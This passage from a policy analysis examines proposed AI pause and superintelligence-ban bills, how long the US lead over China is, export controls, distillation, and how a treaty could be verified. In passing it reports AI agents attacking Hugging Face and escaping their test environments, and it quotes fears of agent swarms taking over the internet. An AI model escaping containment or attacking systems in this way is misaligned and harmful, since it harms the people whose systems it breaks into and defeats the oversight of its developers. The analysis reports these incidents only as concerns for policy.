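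The history of such proposals is mildly reassuring, because an unsuccessful call for a pause evidently didn't discredit later ones. In 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI companies to stop for at least six months, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The companies carried on and no catastrophe followed, yet by 2026 the idea had reached two legislatures. An actual pause would be a harder test of whether support for later proposals survives, because people would lose jobs and investment.

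Waiting has risks too. Scher and colleagues expect verification to become harder as chips spread and AI speeds up its own development. A pause with a review date and a published test for ending it would probably keep more support than one whose end depends on when a department finishes hiring.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Neither bill is close to becoming law. The Senate and House versions of the American bill are still in committee and will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive the proposal then.

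Sanders will have a friendlier Congress for his bill, since Democrats won both houses in November. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda on the first day. But Trump opposes even mandatory licensing, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) notes that Congress has struggled to agree on much milder AI rules. Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the bill.

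Sobel introduced his bill on September 8. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government called a ban the wrong approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that bills from individual MPs rarely become law and often serve to pressure ministers.

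The bill's first full debate was due on November 13, but it may not have taken place. Five days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described another MP's forthcoming debate as the first on the subject.

A Commons committee has since suggested an intermediate option, a regulator that could pause high-risk training and prohibit a model's release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The regulator would hold these powers permanently, and a minister who rejects a ban could still accept this proposal.

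### Why supporters of a halt also want transparency

A ban needs many of the same measures as the low-regret package. Inspectors can't enforce a computing limit without records of who is training what, and MIRI's plan relies partly on mandatory reports and whistleblowers to find hidden chips. Daniel Kokotajlo wants both a delay and far more openness than any current law requires. Reports of dangerous incidents also help persuade the public, and the sponsors of both bills cited the Hugging Face attack or similar incidents.

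Supporters of a ban will accept other partial measures. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a proposal, developed with Sobel, to let a minister shut down British data centres in an emergency. Mondaq reports that the government rejected the idea of a kill switch too.

They fear that politicians will treat disclosure as the solution. On November 30, Burnham told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and might soon improve itself without human involvement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit as his four guardrails. None of them commits anyone to stopping. He hopes other countries will sign an agreement in November 2027, by which time Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher is likely to exist.

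A company could also point to its published framework as proof that it has the risk under control. ControlAI's draft bill rules this out as a defence. A developer that intentionally worked towards superintelligence would be guilty even if it had followed every voluntary code for managing the danger.

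## What one country's rules achieve without international limits

An American ban, licensing requirement or waiting period binds only the developers that American law can reach. As long as the most advanced AI is American, such a rule can delay more dangerous systems worldwide, but only until a developer elsewhere catches up.

### The lead formula

A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. Suppose a leader is *L* months ahead of a rival, both have been advancing at the same pace, and the leader slows to a fraction *s* of that pace. The rival then gains 1 − *s* months on the leader every month:

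```
months until the rival draws level = L / (1 − s)
delay gained by then = (1 − s) × L / (1 − s) = L
```

If the leader is eight months ahead and slows to half speed, the rival catches up after 16 months. By then the leader has made eight months' worth of progress instead of 16, a delay of eight months. The delay is also eight months if the leader halts completely, in which case the rival catches up after eight months, or slows to 90% of full speed, in which case the rival catches up after 80.

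The leader's speed does matter if a dangerous system arrives before the rival catches up. This table shows how much later the world's first dangerous system appears when the leader slows down, again assuming a lead of eight months. The distance to the danger is the time the leader would need to reach it at full speed.

| Leader's speed | Danger 12 months away | Danger 60 months away |
|---|---|---|
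| 90% | 1.3 months later | 6.7 months later |
| 75% | 4 months later | 8 months later, built by the rival |
| 50% | 8 months later, built by the rival | 8 months later, built by the rival |

A gentle slowdown uses up most of the lead if timelines are long, but hardly any if they are short. A government that expects the danger in a year would have to slow its developers to 60% of full speed to gain the full eight months, and its lead would be gone by the time the danger arrived.

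Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei on this limit. Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies' lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slow down more than that, he writes, unrestrained Chinese projects will pull ahead.

### How long the American lead is

Most estimates put Chinese models six to nine months behind American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an average of about seven months from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, based on dozens of tests. It also quotes an estimate of six to nine months from David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser.

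The gap between Chinese and American AI seems to have changed little since early 2025, although NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes China as continuously narrowing it. Amodei wrote in early 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, according to Maginative's *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls*.

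Epoch compares models by public release date. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months when estimating the American lead.

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so their lag behind American companies also suggests how soon anyone might be able to download a model with abilities that an American company restricts. 80,000 Hours advises people to expect any danger posed by today's best American models to come from Chinese models about six months later.

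Amodei thinks the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that slows down alone would have less time than the country as a whole. If its closest competitor is three months behind, it can gain only three months before losing its lead. A law that slows all American developers raises this limit to the national lead of about seven months, even if no other country joins in.

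Seven months may still be too little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to work on alignment. By the simple formula, American rules can't provide even one extra year, so his plan needs a longer lead or slower progress in China.

### Rivals that copy the leader

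The formula treats the rival's pace as fixed, but some of that pace comes from copying the leader. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. These developers train their models on the answers of American ones (distillation). They can also buy training data for less a few months after American companies have used it, follow methods that have already worked, and benefit from stolen secrets.

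The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation cuts that lead by about half. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States at all.

A rival can't catch up completely by copying the leader, so it has to cover the last stretch by itself. That makes the delay American rules could gain closer to 13 or 14 months than to seven. If the leader slowed to half speed and the rival kept its pace, a lead of 13.5 months would last 27 months. This is probably optimistic, because data and methods the rival has already copied remain useful after the leader slows down.

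Delaying the release of models affects the lead differently. If American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might not change much. But the American companies could still use the models to speed up their own research.

Companies are also trying to stop distillation directly. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' full reasoning and detecting suspicious requests have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around these measures. Hiding the reasoning protects less when the model writes software, because customers can still see the code and the steps the model took, and can test whether the code works. Since AI research is mostly software work, rivals can keep copying one of the abilities that matter most.

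### Export controls

A government can also lengthen its lead by slowing the rival. If chip controls reduce the rival to a fraction *v* of the old pace, and the leader slows to a smaller fraction *s*, the result is:

```
months until the rival draws level = L / (v − s)
delay gained by then = (1 − s) × L / (v − s)
```

If a country leads by eight months and export controls hold its rival to 80% of the old pace, the leader can slow to half speed and stay ahead for about 27 months, gaining about 13 months of extra time. If the leader slows only to 80%, the rival never catches up. Good export controls could therefore support a moderate slowdown for years.

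In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an October analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the main American advantage over China is computing power, not a lead of a few months. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China, and that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because extra computing power has diminishing returns in research, he thinks the 3.5-fold advantage might let the American developer do research about 1.9 times as fast as an equally capable Chinese rival. If so, it could slow to about 53% of full speed and still keep pace, even after losing its lead.

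Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* similarly argues for protecting the US advantage in computing power. According to The Decoder, it cites a projection that the Chinese company Huawei will provide only 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic thinks that acting now against distillation and China's access to American computing might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, according to Cryptonewz's *Anthropic Outlines 3 Measures to Keep US Ahead of China in AI*. That would match the year or two Amodei wants, but the lead could come after the superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues consider likely in 2027. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies these measures would restrict.

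US restrictions on chip sales to China have had serious gaps. After they took effect, the most advanced chips went to neighbouring countries, where data centres rented computing power to Chinese companies. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers.

A US Commerce Department rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power. It took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's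 H100 or H200 chips. At half their peak speed, 750 H100s could perform 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, in about five months. So the rule makes it much harder to rent computing power for the very largest models, but a Chinese company could still train a powerful one without triggering it.

The rule may also be vulnerable in court. The Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Congress could settle whether the department has that authority by passing such a bill.

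Amodei wants to go further. Infocom, a Greek technology publication, reports that he would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access and tighten protection against distillation. Trump has allowed some sales, and HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that he might let China buy Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years. China can retaliate against controls by withholding rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, so controls strong enough to support a long slowdown could also disrupt American weapons production.

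### Developers and computing that move abroad

American developers might respond to a strict training limit by building data centres abroad, much as Chinese companies rented foreign chips. If a leading developer moved beyond the reach of American law and kept its pace, the companies that stayed would have little or no lead over it, and the slowdown would achieve almost nothing.

The November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. An American developer could still build there, so it could easily avoid a limit that applied only to training in the United States.

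But the rule also covers some chips after they leave the country. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an owner may need a new licence if a foreign data centre later starts providing the restricted access. Congress could similarly apply a training limit to American companies and American chips wherever they are. A small group of researchers could still move abroad and start a company, but they would need thousands of chips to compete, and American companies design most of the best ones.

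### Rules that help even if China does nothing

Protecting model weights is worth doing whatever other countries decide. A thief who copies the weights can eliminate most of a lead overnight, and Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the weights. Better security makes a slowdown safer, and it also helps a government that does not plan to slow down.

Incident reporting also keeps much of its value. American officials who learn that agents are escaping their test environments can help protect American hospitals and power companies, though they won't learn from these reports whether a Chinese laboratory is hiding the same problem.

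Rules that prevent accidents at home reduce the total risk but can't remove the risk from foreign projects. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading American and Chinese projects each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 19%. If American rules cut the American risk to 2%, the total falls to 11.8%. Even if they eliminated the American risk, the total would still be 10%, unless American developers used their lead to find safer methods that the Chinese project then adopted.

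Preventing accidents may not slow a country down much, because accidents also cause delays. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. A steadier pace might avoid some of those setbacks, though nobody has measured how many.

Restrictions on release lose value sooner. If the US government blocks an American model because it helps people hack, banks and software companies get time to repair their systems. That protection weakens once a Chinese company publishes a model with the same ability, perhaps six or seven months later. One country's ban on superintelligence has the same weakness on a larger scale, because it doesn't protect that country if another one builds superintelligence.

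### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay sets out three steps from company promises to wider limits. Each developer would first accept embedded evaluators. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Their governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. He says the steps could overlap or happen in a different order.

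He makes two arguments for slowing down now that he didn't think applied in 2023. Researchers can learn much more about deception and loss of control from current models than from those of 2023, which were too weak to provide much evidence. Progress has also been much faster since about last summer, because AI now helps build its successors. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

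The second step needs government help, because some kinds of cooperation between competitors raise legal problems. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed the proposal. The open letter from people in the industry also called for international action.

Governments were much less receptive. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Trump replied, "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

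The Chinese objection reflects a real tension in Amodei's position. He wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping the democratic lead "as large as possible", partly by cutting off China's chips. Tighter controls would give the United States more time to slow down safely, but would also make it easier for China to dismiss American talk of shared safety. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. A government that feared permanent inferiority might well take greater risks to catch up.

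### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House called the talks a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's government called them an AI dialogue (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

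In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The exchange could help both countries recognise dangerous models, but it would not oblige either to hold one back.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the Commerce Department announced the new chip rule. Xi asked for more coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. But he also said both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI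 Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

The clearest result was an agreement that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, from The Straits Times, reports that Bessent announced it the next day. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, also from The Straits Times, describes an agreement in principle to explore an incident channel, whose scope and operation are still unclear. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

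None of these agreements limits what either country may train or release. They resemble the restraints recommended in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, which argues that rivals can't rely on a pause they can't verify. It favours human control over lethal force and direct communication in a crisis, because each country benefits from these even if the other cheats. Human control, for example, makes a country less likely to be drawn into a war by its own weapons.

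This explains why the two governments could agree so quickly on human control of weapons, and why that agreement is weak evidence that they are close to limiting AI development. The incident channel might still be useful. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's systems, a quick explanation from Washington could stop Beijing from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack.

### What inspectors would have to check

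A treaty limiting AI development would need inspectors to know where the chips are and what their owners are doing with them. This is harder if the treaty forbids smaller training runs. At the H100 speed used earlier, a secret 100-day run would need about 11,600 chips to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, about 1,160 to reach 10^25, and only about 116 to reach 10^24, the limit MIRI proposes. A government can find a large data centre much more easily than 116 chips in an ordinary office building.

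Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from serving customers, since the same chips can do both. An agreement on the speed of development would be even harder to check, because inspectors would need people inside each company to see how much of its research was done by AI. Amodei calls such embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. But neither country is likely to let the other's officials read its most valuable code, so the two would probably need evaluators they both trusted, or equipment that could confirm compliance without revealing secrets.

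Some of the records already exist or soon will. Under the November rule, chip suppliers are expected to keep evidence of whom foreign data centres serve, and Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. These rules are meant to enforce American export controls, but inspectors could use similar records to enforce a treaty. Such records would leave out many chips made and installed inside China.

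The lead formula also shows how quickly inspectors have to catch a cheat. Suppose the United States and China agree to run at half speed, but China, which is seven months behind, secretly continues at full speed. It would catch up after 14 months, or after seven if the agreement required a complete halt. Inspections that usually uncovered cheating within three or four months could therefore be good enough for the United States, provided the dangerous system was further away than that.

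China would have no such lead to protect it. If the United States cheated, it would start ahead and pull further away, so China has more reason than the United States to demand strict inspections. Chinese officials might find a treaty too risky even if American officials considered it safe enough.

### Restrict first or negotiate first?

Some people think American restrictions have to come before a treaty. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If talks fail because China is determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. He expects making superintelligence safe to take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so he sees a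 domestic pause mainly as a step towards an agreement.

A domestic law would also make an American offer to halt AI training more believable, because a president can't credibly promise China a halt without the power to stop American companies from training a model. If Congress had created that power and officials had used it, Chinese negotiators could judge the offer by what the US had already done. There is little direct evidence that this would persuade Beijing, which might wait for an American pause to erode the US lead before agreeing to anything.

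The strongest argument that domestic restrictions mainly give the lead away is that the first country to build superintelligence might gain lasting control over the others. Even a short period behind China could then matter enormously. Sacks said that because China was only six to nine months behind, "every month counts", and Trump also argues that the United States must not lose its advantage.

But this argument is much stronger against a long pause than against most of the rules Congress is considering. If each model doubles the speed of research and new models would otherwise arrive every 180 days, Amodei's 90-day waiting period would slow a developer to 80% of its former pace. A rival seven months behind would need 35 months to catch up. If models would otherwise arrive every 45 days, the developer would slow to half its former pace and the rival would need 14 months. In either case,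 Congress could review the rule well before the rival caught up.

The size of the lead may never settle the political argument over whether to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks fear of China will keep raising the lead people demand, however large the actual lead becomes. Legislators could avoid this by stating in the law how many months of the lead the country is willing to give up, who will measure the lead, and what happens to the restrictions when those months run out.

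Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and he welcomed the incident channel while asking the government to hold firm on export controls. If Lifland is right that safety work will take many years, slowing down only as much as the American lead allows won't be enough, and the United States would need China's agreement however good its domestic laws were. If a year or two is enough, a longer lead might provide that time. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate without waiting for a deal, which seems right for the modest slowdowns now under discussion, though a halt lasting decades would require one.
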